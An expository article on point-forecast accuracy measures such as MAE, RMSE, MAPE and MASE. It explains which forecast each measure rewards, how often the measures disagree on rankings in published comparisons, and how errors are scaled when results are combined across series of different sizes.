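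The remedy also limits the common advice to report several measures. Gneiting accepts that advice if all the measures are consistent for the same quantity. If a competition's measures are not, he thinks entrants should be free to submit a separate forecast for each. He criticises a U.S. Census Bureau plan to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including RMSE and MAPE, because no single set of estimates can minimise both. The conflict is probably small for accurate estimates. With a lognormal $\sigma$ of 0.05, the best estimates under the two measures differ by less than 0.4%.

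Researchers and companies have tended to use different measures. Of the 32 articles that compared forecasts in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, 21 used squared error and 8 used percentage error. In three surveys of businesses and organisations that Gneiting collected, dating from 1995 to 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error and at most 10% used squared error. A company that uses MAPE to judge a method researchers tuned to squared error will therefore tend to find its forecasts too high.

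### Models fitted on logarithms

Forecasters often take the logarithm of a series before fitting a model, particularly if its seasonal swings grow with its level, as those of the airline series do. They then take the exponential of the forecast to return to the original scale. This preserves the order of outcomes, and therefore the median, but not the mean. If the logarithm has a symmetric distribution, the exponential of its mean is the median of sales, and the forecasts are too low on average. If sales are lognormal, multiplying the forecast by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the logarithm, restores the mean.

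Software packages differ in whether they make this correction. According to RDocumentation's *BoxCox*, the R package forecast returns medians unless the user asks for an adjustment. The newer R package fable adjusts automatically and returns means. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* describes an option for choosing either the prediction with the lowest expected absolute error or the one with the lowest expected squared error.

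The same model can therefore look like two competing methods. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the median is 100, one package forecasts 100 and the other 113.3. The first forecast has a 3% lower expected MAE, and the second has a 2% lower expected RMSE. A user who compared them on MAE alone might conclude that the first package had the better model. The gap between the forecasts usually grows with the horizon, because uncertainty does. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 one month ahead and 0.5 twelve months ahead, the uncorrected forecast is 4% below the mean at one month and 12% below it at twelve.

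R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) describes the median as acceptable for many purposes. Leaving the back-transformed forecast uncorrected is a problem only if the user needs a mean or scores the forecast by RMSE.

### Forecasting zero every month

The best forecast under MAE can be useless. If a spare part sells in fewer than half of all months, its median monthly sales are zero, so zero is the best forecast under MAE. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) gives three examples of parts that sell an average of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6 units a month, with sales following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for customers who arrive independently. The expected scores of two constant forecasts, zero and the true average, are as follows.

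| Average sales | MAE, forecast of zero | MAE, forecast of the average | RMSE, forecast of zero | RMSE, forecast of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | **0.05** | 0.10 | 0.229 | **0.224** |
| 0.3 | **0.30** | 0.44 | 0.62 | **0.55** |
| 0.6 | **0.60** | 0.66 | 0.98 | **0.77** |

Forecasting zero gives the lowest MAE in all three cases, but a shop that followed this forecast would never stock the part. Zero is the best forecast under MAE for any Poisson series that averages less than about 0.69 sales a month. Above that, the best forecast under MAE is a whole number of one or more, which may be well above or below the average.

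A simulation in *Are you sure you’re precise?*, on the blog Modern Forecasting, shows the same thing with larger sales. Demand was zero about 60% of the time and otherwise around 30 units. The simulation compared a forecast of zero with the average of the first 100 periods, scoring both on the next 50. The zero forecast had the lower MAE, 12.4 against 15.4, but a much higher MSE, 418 against 265.

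WAPE and MASE have the same weakness as MAE because they rank methods in the same order. A zero forecast always has a WAPE of exactly 100%, because its absolute errors equal the sales. For the part that averages 0.6 sales a month, forecasting the average has an expected total error of about 110% of sales, so it looks worse than the zero forecast. Kolassa advises anyone who reports MAE for such series to report the bias as well. The zero forecast's bias would stand out because it equals average sales.

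### Adding months into a year

A dairy that forecasts each month may also want a forecast for the year, and it will expect the twelve monthly forecasts to add up to the yearly one. Mean forecasts always do, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when the months depend on one another. Medians and the best forecasts under MAPE generally don't add up this way.

Take twelve independent months, each lognormal with a median of 100 thousand litres and $\sigma = 0.5$.

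| Measure | Best forecast for one month | Twelve of them added up | Best forecast for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 113.3 | 1,360 | 1,360 |
| MAE | 100 | 1,200 | about 1,340 |
| MAPE | 77.9 | 935 | about 1,310 |

For the year, the best forecasts under the three measures are within 4% of one another, while for the month they differ by more than 30%. High and low months partly cancel over a year, so the annual total is much less skewed than the monthly one and less uncertain relative to its size. Adding up the monthly medians gives a total 11% below the annual median, and adding up the best monthly forecasts under MAPE gives a total 29% below the best annual forecast under MAPE.

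The size of the gap depends on how the months move together. If every month of a year were high or low by the same percentage, the year would be as uncertain as a single month, and the monthly forecasts would add up to the yearly forecast under all three measures. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) works through other cases for two skewed series that each average 2. The best forecast under MAPE is 0.69 for each series, which adds up to 1.39. The best MAPE forecast for their total is 1.67 if the two are strongly positively correlated, 2.67 if they are unrelated and 3.56 if they tend to move in opposite directions. Under RMSE, the best forecast for the total is 4 in every case.

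The paper concludes that RMSE is the measure to use when forecasts must add up, or MAE if the distributions are symmetric. It compares expecting the best forecasts under MAPE to add up with expecting 95% quantiles to add up. A 95% quantile is the level that sales stay below with 95% probability. Few statisticians would expect such quantiles to add up, since two shops rarely have an exceptionally good month at the same time.

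### Matching the fit to the score

A method's forecasts depend on the error measure used to fit it. Minimising squared errors on past data steers the forecasts towards the mean, and minimising absolute errors steers them towards the median. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) recommends using matching measures for fitting and scoring. He advises forecasters to start with the decision that the forecast serves, work out whether it calls for a mean, a median or something else, choose the measure to suit, and only then fit a model.

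Modern Forecasting argues that the choice of score should depend on the problem, not on the fitting method. It objects to reading this rule to mean that a model fitted by squared errors should be scored only with squared errors. The rule itself is compatible with this position. If the problem calls for a median, MAE is the right score for every candidate, including models fitted by squared errors. Those models will start at a disadvantage, which refitting them or converting their forecasts could remove.

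Choosing among fitted methods by an error measure has the same effect as fitting them to that measure. Picking the method with the lowest MAPE favours low forecasts, as Tofallis also finds in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, even if the forecaster fitted every candidate by minimising squared errors.

Converting a forecast to suit each measure is easy if the method produces a predictive distribution. Many methods can simulate, say, 1,000 possible values of next July's sales. The average of those values is the forecast to score by RMSE, and the middle value is the one to score by MAE. For MAPE, the forecast is the value at which the running total of reciprocals (one divided by each value), added in order from the lowest value up, reaches half of the full total. All three forecasts come from the same model, so they differ only because of the choice of measure.

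## How often do the measures disagree about the best method?

When scores are averaged over many series, the common measures usually rank forecasting methods similarly. They nearly always agree on which methods are poor, but agree less on which are best. On a single series, the best method can change with the measure almost half the time.

Most comparisons report agreement as a Spearman rank correlation. If $d_i$ is the difference between method $i$'s places in two rankings of $n$ methods, then

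$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings have a rank correlation of 1, unrelated rankings about 0 and exactly opposite rankings −1. The correlation can be high even when two measures disagree about the best method. If they rank ten methods identically except that the first two swap places, the correlation is still 0.99.

### Economic series in 1992

*Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* used 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 1982. Armstrong and Collopy ranked 11 simple methods on the annual series, including a linear trend, a moving average and several kinds of exponential smoothing. They made each ranking once with each of six measures, which included RMSE and MAPE but not MAE. A third measure was the median percentage error, and the other three compared each method's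 error with that of the plain naive forecast.

The table gives correlations between rankings of the one-year-ahead forecasts, first on a subsample of 18 series and then on all 90. A method's relative error is its absolute error divided by the naive forecast's.

| Rankings compared | 18 series | 90 series |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE and MAPE | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| RMSE and median percentage error | 0.42 | 0.82 |
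| RMSE and median relative error | −0.31 | 0.79 |
| MAPE and median percentage error | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Average of all 15 pairs of measures | 0.34 | 0.68 |

Armstrong and Collopy took the rise in the average correlation from 0.34 to 0.68 as a sign that all six measures assess the same underlying accuracy and that small samples obscure it. The correlation between RMSE and MAPE hardly changed. With only 11 methods, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation beyond ±0.6 about one time in twenty, so 0.51 is weak evidence that RMSE and MAPE agree at all.

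The low correlation may arise partly because RMSE and MAPE depend most on different series. Each annual series supplied one error per horizon, and the study squared those errors in their original units before averaging them across series, so a series measured in millions outweighs one measured in tens. MAPE removes the units but gives most weight to series with small actual values. The low correlation therefore reflects the mixing of units as well as the difference between squared and percentage errors. Units aren't mixed when a forecaster compares methods on one series, and Armstrong and Collopy caution that their conclusions need not apply to that case.

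They also tested whether a measure ranks the methods consistently, by ranking them on five separate subsamples and correlating the rankings from each pair of subsamples.

| Forecasts | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.14 | 0.59 |
| Eight quarters ahead | −0.13 | 0.61 |
| One year ahead | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Six years ahead | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 |

RMSE gave the more repeatable ranking only for forecasts six years ahead. The most repeatable measure overall was the share of series on which a method beats the naive forecast, with an average of 0.70. MAPE would need 49 annual series, and RMSE 170, to match the statistical significance that this share reached with 18 series one year ahead.

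When methods were ranked on one-year-ahead forecasts for a set of 18 series, the RMSE and MAPE rankings correlated at 0.44. Between two different sets of 18 series, the RMSE rankings correlated at only 0.26 on average, and the MAPE rankings at 0.49. Using different series changed the rankings about as much as switching the measure did. A small study that finds different winners under RMSE and MAPE might also have found a different winner under RMSE alone with other series.

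### Averages over many series

*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2022) is a large empirical study of whether the ranking of methods changes much with the measure. It covers measures commonly used by researchers and companies, and concentrates on average ranked accuracy. The discrepancies were small, especially between measures of the same category, such as two percentage measures. An average can hide many changes on individual series, because a method may gain a place on one series and lose one on another.

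Results on real monthly data are similar. Ebrahim and colleagues report both sMAPE and MASE, the rescaled MAE, for 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. They scored 26 methods, some of them variants of one model, over an 18-month test period. The two rankings have a correlation of about 0.93. FFORMA, a contest entry that combines several forecasts according to the features of each series, came first on both measures, and the seasonal naive forecast came last.

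The measures disagree about the middle of the ranking. One contest entry placed eighth on sMAPE and fifteenth on MASE. It moved that far because the methods' scores were very close, with those ranked fifth to sixteenth on sMAPE all scoring between 8.01% and 8.25%.

How a study averages its errors can affect the ranking more than which measure it uses. On the 101 economic series that Ebrahim and colleagues forecast from January 2025 onwards, TimesFM-2.5 came ninth of ten methods on mean MASE, at 0.608, but first on median MASE, at 0.404. Automatic ARIMA was first on the mean, at 0.540, and second on the median, at 0.411. A few very poor forecasts can raise a method's mean without affecting its median.

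### Ten models on payment traffic

The most detailed comparison of absolute and squared errors is in *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Ant Group, the company behind the payment platform Alipay. *QUITOBENCH* scored ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to Alipay's applications, recorded every ten minutes or every hour. Five were neural networks trained on this kind of data, three were foundation models given no further training, and two were exponential smoothing and the seasonal naive forecast. Each model forecast every series under 18 set-ups, which varied the horizon, the length of history the model could use and whether it handled related series together.

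Xue and colleagues counted each series under each set-up as one case, which gave 23,220 cases. They ranked the models from 1 to 10 in each case, once by MAE and once by MSE, and then averaged the ranks over all cases.

| Model | Type | Average rank, MAE | Place | Average rank, MSE | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained network | 2.86 | 1 | 2.56 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 3.36 | 2 | 4.84 | 5 |
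| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 4.21 | 3 | 5.00 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained network | 4.35 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 4.36 | 5 | 5.45 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained network | 4.67 | 6 | 4.07 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained network | 5.51 | 7 | 4.56 | 4 |
| DLinear | Trained network | 7.26 | 8 | 6.58 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Simple method | 9.17 | 9 | 8.99 | 9 |
| Seasonal naive | Simple method | 9.25 | 10 | 9.63 | 10 |

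The squared differences in rank sum to 44, so the rank correlation is 1 − 264/990 = 0.73. Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the measure. That is true of CrossFormer's first place and the bottom three models, but much of the 0.73 comes from those models. The correlation is only 0.21 among the top seven models, and −0.26 among the six between CrossFormer and DLinear.

The three foundation models keep the same order under MAE and MSE, with Chronos-2 first, TimesFM-2.5 second and TiRex third. The five trained networks also keep their order. Only the ranking between the two types changes. On MAE, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 are ahead of every trained network except CrossFormer, while on MSE all three foundation models are behind four of the five trained networks.

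Xue and colleagues attribute the reordering to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors. A more specific explanation may be that they trained all five networks to minimise MSE and used MSE to choose their settings, which steers the forecasts towards the mean. The foundation models had no such training on these data. All five networks have a better average rank on MSE than on MAE, and all three foundation models have a worse one. Retraining the networks on absolute errors and ranking all the models again would test this inference.

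Hewamalage and colleagues criticise published comparisons with the opposite mismatch, in which researchers score every method by MAE but train their own method on absolute errors and the competing methods on squared errors.

#### From the overall ranking to single cases

CrossFormer comes first overall on both MAE and MSE, but the model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of cases. Both can be true because CrossFormer, with an average rank of 2.86, is often beaten in individual cases, and it can lead overall without winning the same cases under both measures. The leading models are also close. CrossFormer's average MAE was 0.279 and Chronos-2's was 0.314, a gap of only 0.07 times the standard deviation of their difference across cases. Small changes in how much large errors count can easily change which model wins a single case.

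Agreement also varied with the type of series. Xue and colleagues sorted the series by the strength of their trend, the strength of their daily seasonality, and their forecastability, which measures how much of the variation comes from a few regular cycles. The table gives the correlation between the MAE and MSE rankings for each of the eight combinations.

| Seasonality | Forecastability | Strong trend | Weak trend |
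|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Weak | Low | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Strong | High | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Strong | Low | 0.44 | 0.60 |

They say the rankings diverge when forecastability is low, but strong seasonality has just as large an effect. The correlation between the rankings averages 0.86 for the four weakly seasonal types of series and 0.65 for the four strongly seasonal ones. The foundation models did best on seasonal series, so they could drop more places there. On the strongly seasonal series with a strong trend and low forecastability, the three foundation models took the first three places on MAE, but four trained networks ranked above them on MSE.

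CrossFormer had the best average rank on MSE in all eight types, but a foundation model had the best average rank on MAE in three of them, all strongly seasonal. When Xue and colleagues averaged the MSE values for the same forecasts instead of the ranks, CrossFormer was best in only three types.

Averaging over more cases does not always increase agreement between the measures. Within each of the 18 set-ups, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 and averaged 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for all set-ups together. Agreement was strongest when the models could use only 96 past observations, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.95. With so little history, the trained networks were clearly ahead, with an average MAE 25% lower than that of the foundation models. With longer histories, the foundation models were ahead on MAE. Pooling the set-ups therefore narrows the gap between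 the two types of model, so the choice of measure has more influence on their order.

### A reversal on seasonal monthly data

The simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues seems to show a more serious conflict. They generated 7,200 series, 200 for each combination of nine known processes and four lengths, and forecast the next 12 steps with six methods. One process imitates monthly data whose seasonal pattern drifts from year to year. On this process, the seasonal naive forecast had the lowest MAPE, but automatic ARIMA had the lowest MASE for series of 48 months or longer. Ebrahim and colleagues attribute the difference to MAPE's asymmetry.

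The two rankings in that comparison cover different data. The MAPE scores are averages over all four lengths, but the ARIMA result leaves out 24 months. Averaging MASE over all four lengths as well gives the following.

| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 200 months | Average MASE | Average MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | **1.03** | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | **1.03** | **2.36%** |
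| TimesFM-3 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 2.80% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.28 | **1.01** | **0.89** | **0.89** | 1.27 | 2.86% |
| Combination of three methods | 3.08 | 1.40 | 1.84 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 4.54% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.60 | 1.72 | 2.41 | 1.09 | 2.20 | 4.99% |
| Theta | 4.15 | 1.94 | 2.91 | 4.16 | 3.29 | 7.47% |

On this basis the two measures rank all six methods in the same order. The apparent reversal comes from the 24-month series, where automatic ARIMA's error was more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast. Two years of data contain only two examples of each month, and the software chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series. From 48 months upward it chose seasonal models and the forecasts were better, but one very poor result in four put automatic ARIMA third on average.

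MAPE's asymmetry is also a poor explanation because it should hardly matter on these data. The values are around 100 and typical errors are 2% to 3%. For a lognormal distribution with uncertainty of that size, the best forecast under MAPE is only about 0.1% below the median. Settling the question completely would require MAPE scores for each of the four lengths, but the paper gives only their average.

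On seven of the eight processes for which MAPE exists, the method with the lowest average MAPE also had the lowest average MASE. The exception was a trending process on which several methods performed almost equally well. The combination of three methods had the lowest MASE there, 4.26 against 4.31 for TimesFM-3, while TimesFM-3 had the lowest MAPE, 9.21% against 9.39% for the combination.

The simulation shows more clearly that the method with the best average can be the wrong choice for a particular series length. On a second seasonal process, with a slow trend, TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE and MAPE, but it did not have the lowest MASE at any of the four lengths. The seasonal naive forecast was best on MASE with 24 months of data, automatic ARIMA with 48 and 200, and the combination with 96. With 200 months, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.63, against 0.69 for TimesFM-3.

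### Intermittent series

The ninth process produced intermittent series, in which each month had a 30% chance of a sale and was otherwise zero. MAPE is undefined for these series, and the table gives the results on other measures with 48 months of history. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE. The series have no season, so the simplest benchmark repeats the latest value.

| Method | MASE | RMSSE | sMAPE |
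|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 1.07 | 0.94 | **84.7%** |
| Theta | 0.98 | 0.75 | 172.5% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 0.99 | 0.73 | 170.7% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.96 | **0.72** | 170.6% |
| Combination of three methods | 0.97 | 0.72 | 171.0% |
| TimesFM-3 | **0.71** | 0.77 | 196.2% |

A different method is best on each measure, and some of the margins are large. TimesFM-3 leads clearly on MASE, is fifth of six on RMSSE and comes last on sMAPE. Using the latest value as the forecast is last on MASE and RMSSE but has less than half the sMAPE of any other method. The latest value is exactly zero about 70% of the time, so it often scores 0% in months without sales. TimesFM-3 usually forecasts a number close to zero but not equal to it, which scores 200% in those months.

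TimesFM-3's success on MASE is less impressive than it looks. Its point forecast is the median of its predictive distribution, which is near zero because the data contain so many zeros. Forecasting zero every month gave an even lower MASE, between 0.67 and 0.72 across the four history lengths, against 0.68 to 0.78 for TimesFM-3. Ebrahim and colleagues then replaced the median with the average of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles, which approximates the mean. With 48 months of history, its RMSSE fell from 0.77 to 0.72, level with automatic ARIMA. Its MASE rose to between 0.92 and 1.00 across the four lengths, no better than the classical methods. Much of the disagreement between MASE and RMSSE therefore came from the choice of which summary of the distribution to report, rather than from how well each method modelled the series.

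Even on MASE alone, the comparison between TimesFM-3 and the latest value depends on whether one averages the errors or counts the series each method forecasts better. TimesFM-3 had the lower average error, but it was slightly less accurate on 65% to 72% of the series. The latest value did very badly on the remaining series, typically because the last month had a large sale and the forecast repeated it for a year.

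### Chance disagreements and lasting ones

Measures can disagree about the best method by chance or because of a lasting difference between the methods. Chance matters most when two methods are almost equally good, and a short calculation shows how often chance alone can make the measures disagree.

Suppose two methods are equally accurate and their errors are independent from month to month. Over a test year, their difference in MAE and their difference in MAPE are each as likely to be positive as negative, and approximately normal. If $r$ is the correlation between the two differences, the probability that they have opposite signs, so that the measures pick different winners, is

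$$P(\text{different winners}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos r.$$

When errors are of similar size in every month, $r$ depends only on the actual values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_h 1/y_{T+h}}{\sqrt{H\sum_h 1/y_{T+h}^2}}.$$

For the 1960 airline passengers, $r$ is 0.99, and the best method would differ between the two measures about 5% of the time. For the garden-hose shop, with its tenfold difference between January and July, $r$ is 0.77 and the best method would differ 22% of the time. The same reasoning applies to RMSE and MAE, where $r$ depends on the distribution of the errors. With normal errors, $r$ is 0.94 and the best method differs about 11% of the time. With Laplace errors, $r$ is 0.89 and it differs about 15% of the time.

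These figures are for two equally accurate methods. With ten such methods, near ties for first place are more common, so the best method is more likely to differ between measures. More test data make chance disagreements rarer when one method is really better on both measures, but don't help when the methods are equally accurate, in which case the choice hardly matters.

If one method forecasts the mean of a skewed distribution and another forecasts its median, the first will have the lower RMSE and the second the lower MAE, however long the test is. The split between trained networks and foundation models in the Alipay data persisted over 23,220 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The TimesFM-3 results on intermittent series are a clearer example, because changing the summary the model reported largely removed its disadvantage on RMSSE.

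None of these comparisons sorted its series by skewness, so the claim that disagreement grows with skewness rests mainly on the theory of best forecasts and on the intermittent series, which are both skewed and full of zeros. In a related case, *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* simulated data whose scatter grew with their level and found that MAPE was much worse at selecting the right model than a measure based on the logarithm of forecast divided by actual value. The evidence that the measures disagree more when methods are closely matched is more direct, since the largest changes in rank in both the Alipay and the M4 comparisons were among methods with similar scores.

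The level at which a company scores its forecasts can matter more than the choice of error measure. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares forecasting methods on marketplace data. When forecasts were scored on the total across all buyers, a baseline method ranked second of 19 by WAPE and first by RMSSE. When they were scored on individual buyers, the same method ranked 23rd of 25 by RMSSE, and weighting each buyer by average monthly volume raised it only to 20th. A total smooths out individual buyers' irregular purchases, and the methods differed mainly in how well they handled those purchases.

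## How can errors be combined across series of different sizes?

A company that forecasts hundreds of products usually wants one score per method, so it has to combine errors from series of very different sizes. If it averages the RMSEs or MAEs, the largest series dominate the result. Forecasters therefore divide each series' errors by a number that reflects its size before averaging. MAPE divides by the actual values. MASE and its squared counterpart, RMSSE, divide by a naive forecast's error on the past data. Relative measures divide by a benchmark's error over the same test period.

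### Large series dominate a plain average

Suppose the dairy sells about 5,000 litres of milk and about 50 litres of buttermilk a month. For each product, each of two forecasting methods misses by the same amount every month, so the method's RMSE equals its MAE.

| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Miss, milk (litres) | 200 | 170 |
| Miss, buttermilk (litres) | 5 | 25 |
| Average of the two MAEs | 102.5 | **97.5** |
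| Average percentage error | **7.0%** | 26.7% |

Q has the lower average MAE because it is 30 litres closer on milk, which outweighs being 20 litres further out on buttermilk. But its buttermilk forecasts are off by half of buttermilk sales. Buttermilk contributes only 5 of P's 205 litres of error, so a method could forecast it very badly and still have a low average MAE.

The ranking also depends on the units. If the dairy recorded milk in thousands of litres and buttermilk in litres, the average MAE would be 2.6 for P and 12.6 for Q, and P would rank ahead of Q.

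Large series have more weight in a pooled MSE than in a pooled MAE because MSE squares the errors. If errors grow in proportion to sales, a product that sells 100 times as much counts 100 times as much in a pooled MAE and 10,000 times as much in a pooled MSE. For example, if 996 series have errors of about 10 and five have errors of about 1,000, those five account for 33% of the total absolute error but 98% of the total squared error.

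### The Bayesian method and the five series

Something similar happened with the M-competition, the 1982 contest in which forecasters tried their methods on 1,001 economic and business series. According to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, the economist Arnold Zellner concluded in 1986 that the Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. The statistician Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and found that five series dominated the RMSE rankings, while the other 996 had little effect on them.

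Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, also found that when a method had a good MSE in the competition, this was entirely due to the scale of a small number of series.

According to *Forecast Error Measures* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2016), Zellner also argued that forecasters should score a method by the criterion they used to fit it. Fildes and Makridakis replied that a single forecast has too many uses for this to be practical, and that there was little evidence that it changed how methods compare. Later results on intermittent series weaken their second point, since TimesFM-3's score there changed a good deal when it reported a mean instead of a median. But Zellner's argument doesn't justify his ranking, because minimising squared errors on each series separately gives no reason to add squared dollars to squared tonnes.

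Few forecasters seem to have worried about this at the time. In a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts, both practitioners and academics chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods in general. Only 2% preferred Theil's U2, which avoids the problem by dividing a method's RMSE by the plain naive forecast's RMSE.

### What percentages solve, and three series on which they fail

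MAPE has no units, so milk and buttermilk count equally. In the example above, it ranks P first whichever unit the dairy uses. It was the main measure in the M-competition, but zeros and small actual values make it suitable only for products that sell steadily in large quantities.

Percentage errors also don't account for how hard each series is to forecast. Suppose a power company's demand typically differs by 2% from the same month a year earlier, and a toy maker's sales differ by 40%. A forecast that misses electricity demand by 4% has twice the error of repeating last year's figure, while one that misses toy sales by 20% has half. Yet by MAPE, the electricity forecast looks five times better.

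One alternative is to divide each error by a benchmark's error for the same month. If the actual value is 115, the method's forecast 120 and the plain naive forecast 105, the errors are 5 and 10 and the relative error is 0.5. This adjusts for both the units and how hard the value is to forecast. It fails if the benchmark is exactly right, because the divisor is then zero. Armstrong and Collopy, who recommended relative errors in 1992, had to replace every value above 10 with 10 and every value below 0.01 with 0.01.

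*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* shows how often these problems arise in ordinary data. Hyndman and Koehler took three series: one from the M3 competition, the monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They forecast each with four common methods (the historical average, the naive forecast and two kinds of exponential smoothing), then calculated the measures that earlier authors had recommended for comparisons across series.

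Many of the results were infinite or undefined. The Disney and lubricant series contain zeros, which rule out percentage errors. The relative measures failed on the M3 series because some consecutive values were the same, which gives the naive forecast an error of zero. sMAPE was sometimes negative. Hyndman and Koehler point out that repeated values, zeros and negative numbers are all common in real data. Of the measures in their tables, only MASE, which they were proposing, worked on all three series.

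### MASE and RMSSE

MASE avoids these failures by dividing by an average over the whole past record, which is very unlikely to be zero. Calculating MASE for a monthly series takes four steps.

1. Take the training data, $y_1$ to $y_T$, and find the difference between each month and the same month a year earlier.
2. Average the absolute differences. The result is the scale, which equals the MAE of the seasonal naive forecast on the training data.
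3. Divide each error in the test period by the scale.
4. Average the absolute values of these scaled errors.

In symbols,

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|e_{T+h}|}{\frac{1}{T-12}\sum_{t=13}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-12}|}.$$

The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the ordinary MAE by a scale. For monthly data with a yearly season, the scale is the average absolute difference between each past value and the value for the same month a year earlier, so it is zero only if every past month equals the same month a year earlier. For a series without a season, the scale uses the difference between each value and the one before it. The scale has the same units as the errors, so the units cancel.

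RMSSE does the same with squares:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}e_{T+h}^2}{\frac{1}{T-12}\sum_{t=13}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-12})^2}}.$$

For the airline series, the training data run from 1949 to 1959 and give 120 yearly differences. Their absolute values add up to 3,654 thousand passengers, so the scale for MASE is 30.5 thousand. The scale for RMSSE, the root of their mean square, is 34.5 thousand. In January 1960 the seasonal naive forecast was 57 thousand too low, an error of 1.87 on the MASE scale, and the fixed-growth forecast was 9.7 thousand too low, an error of 0.32. The scores over the twelve months of 1960 are as follows.

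| Forecast | MAE (thousands) | MASE | RMSE (thousands) | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 47.8 | 1.57 | 50.7 | 1.47 |
| Fixed growth | 13.28 | 0.44 | 16.84 | 0.49 |
| Percentage growth | 13.43 | 0.44 | 16.84 | 0.49 |

On a single series, the scale is the same for every method, so MASE gives the same ranking as MAE, and RMSSE the same ranking as RMSE. Scaling matters only when the forecaster averages over several series. Suppose the seasonal naive forecast missed the dairy's milk sales by 250 litres on average and its buttermilk sales by 10. Method P's scaled errors for milk and buttermilk are 0.8 and 0.5, which average to a MASE of 0.65, while Method Q's are 0.68 and 2.5, which average to 1.59.

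This average gives milk and buttermilk equal weight, which the dairy may not want. If both sell at the same price per litre, milk brings in 99% of the revenue. Weighting the scaled errors by revenue gives P a score of 0.80 and Q a score of 0.70, so Q again scores better. Scaling removes the accidental weights that come from units and size, but the forecaster still has to decide how much weight each series should get.

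### Why a score above 1 need not mean a bad forecast

According to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a MASE above 1 means that the error is larger than the average naive error on the *training* data. The forecast may still have beaten the naive forecast over the test period, which may have been harder to predict than the past. For example, the seasonal naive forecast itself scored 1.57 on the airline series in 1960, and its score varies widely with the test year.

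| Test year | Scale from earlier years (thousands) | MAE of seasonal naive (thousands) | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 30.6 | 12.6 | 0.41 |
| 1959 | 28.6 | 47.3 | 1.66 |
| 1960 | 30.5 | 47.8 | 1.57 |

The seasonal naive method is the same in all three years, but it scored well in 1958 because traffic hardly grew that year. A forecast with a MASE of 0.9 would have been much worse than this benchmark in 1958 and much better in 1960, so it helps to report the benchmark's MASE next to the forecast's.

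MASE also depends on the horizon if the errors are scaled by those of the plain naive forecast, which predicts only one step ahead on the training data. Suppose a price changes each month by an independent random amount. The latest price is then the best possible forecast, and its average error grows with the square root of the horizon. Even this forecast has an expected MASE of about 3.5 twelve months ahead and 2.4 on average over the whole year. Hyndman and Koehler scaled the errors this way at every horizon when they applied MASE to the M3 data, and they interpreted a value of 2 as an error twice the size of the typical one-step naive error in the past.

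The seasonal scale largely avoids this for monthly data, because the seasonal naive forecast uses the same month of the last observed year at every horizon up to twelve. But a reader has to know which scale a study used. With the plain naive scale, which is 24.1 thousand for the airline series, the seasonal naive forecast's MASE for 1960 would be 1.99 instead of 1.57, and the fixed-growth forecast's 0.55 instead of 0.44. The scale also depends on the length of the record. If the training data began in 1954, the seasonal scale would be 37.9 thousand and the scores 1.26 and 0.35. Discarding old data would lower every method's MASE on this series by a fifth without improving any forecast, and would give the series less weight in an average over many.

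### Averaging ratios

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, make two main criticisms of MASE. The first is that its arithmetic average overrates the benchmark. Suppose a method has half the benchmark's MAE on one series and twice it on another. The average of the ratios 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, so the benchmark seems better. If the two methods swap roles, the ratios become 2 and 0.5 and the average is still 1.25, so the original method, now the benchmark, seems better.

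Their second criticism is that a few series with very small scales can dominate the average, particularly when the record is short. If 99 series have a MASE of 0.9 and one has a MASE of 30 because its sales barely changed in the past, the average is 1.19. Small scales therefore cause some of the same problems in MASE that small actual values cause in MAPE, though less often, because the scale is an average over many months. Leaving out extreme values is an imperfect fix, because nearly all of them are high and removing them lowers the average.

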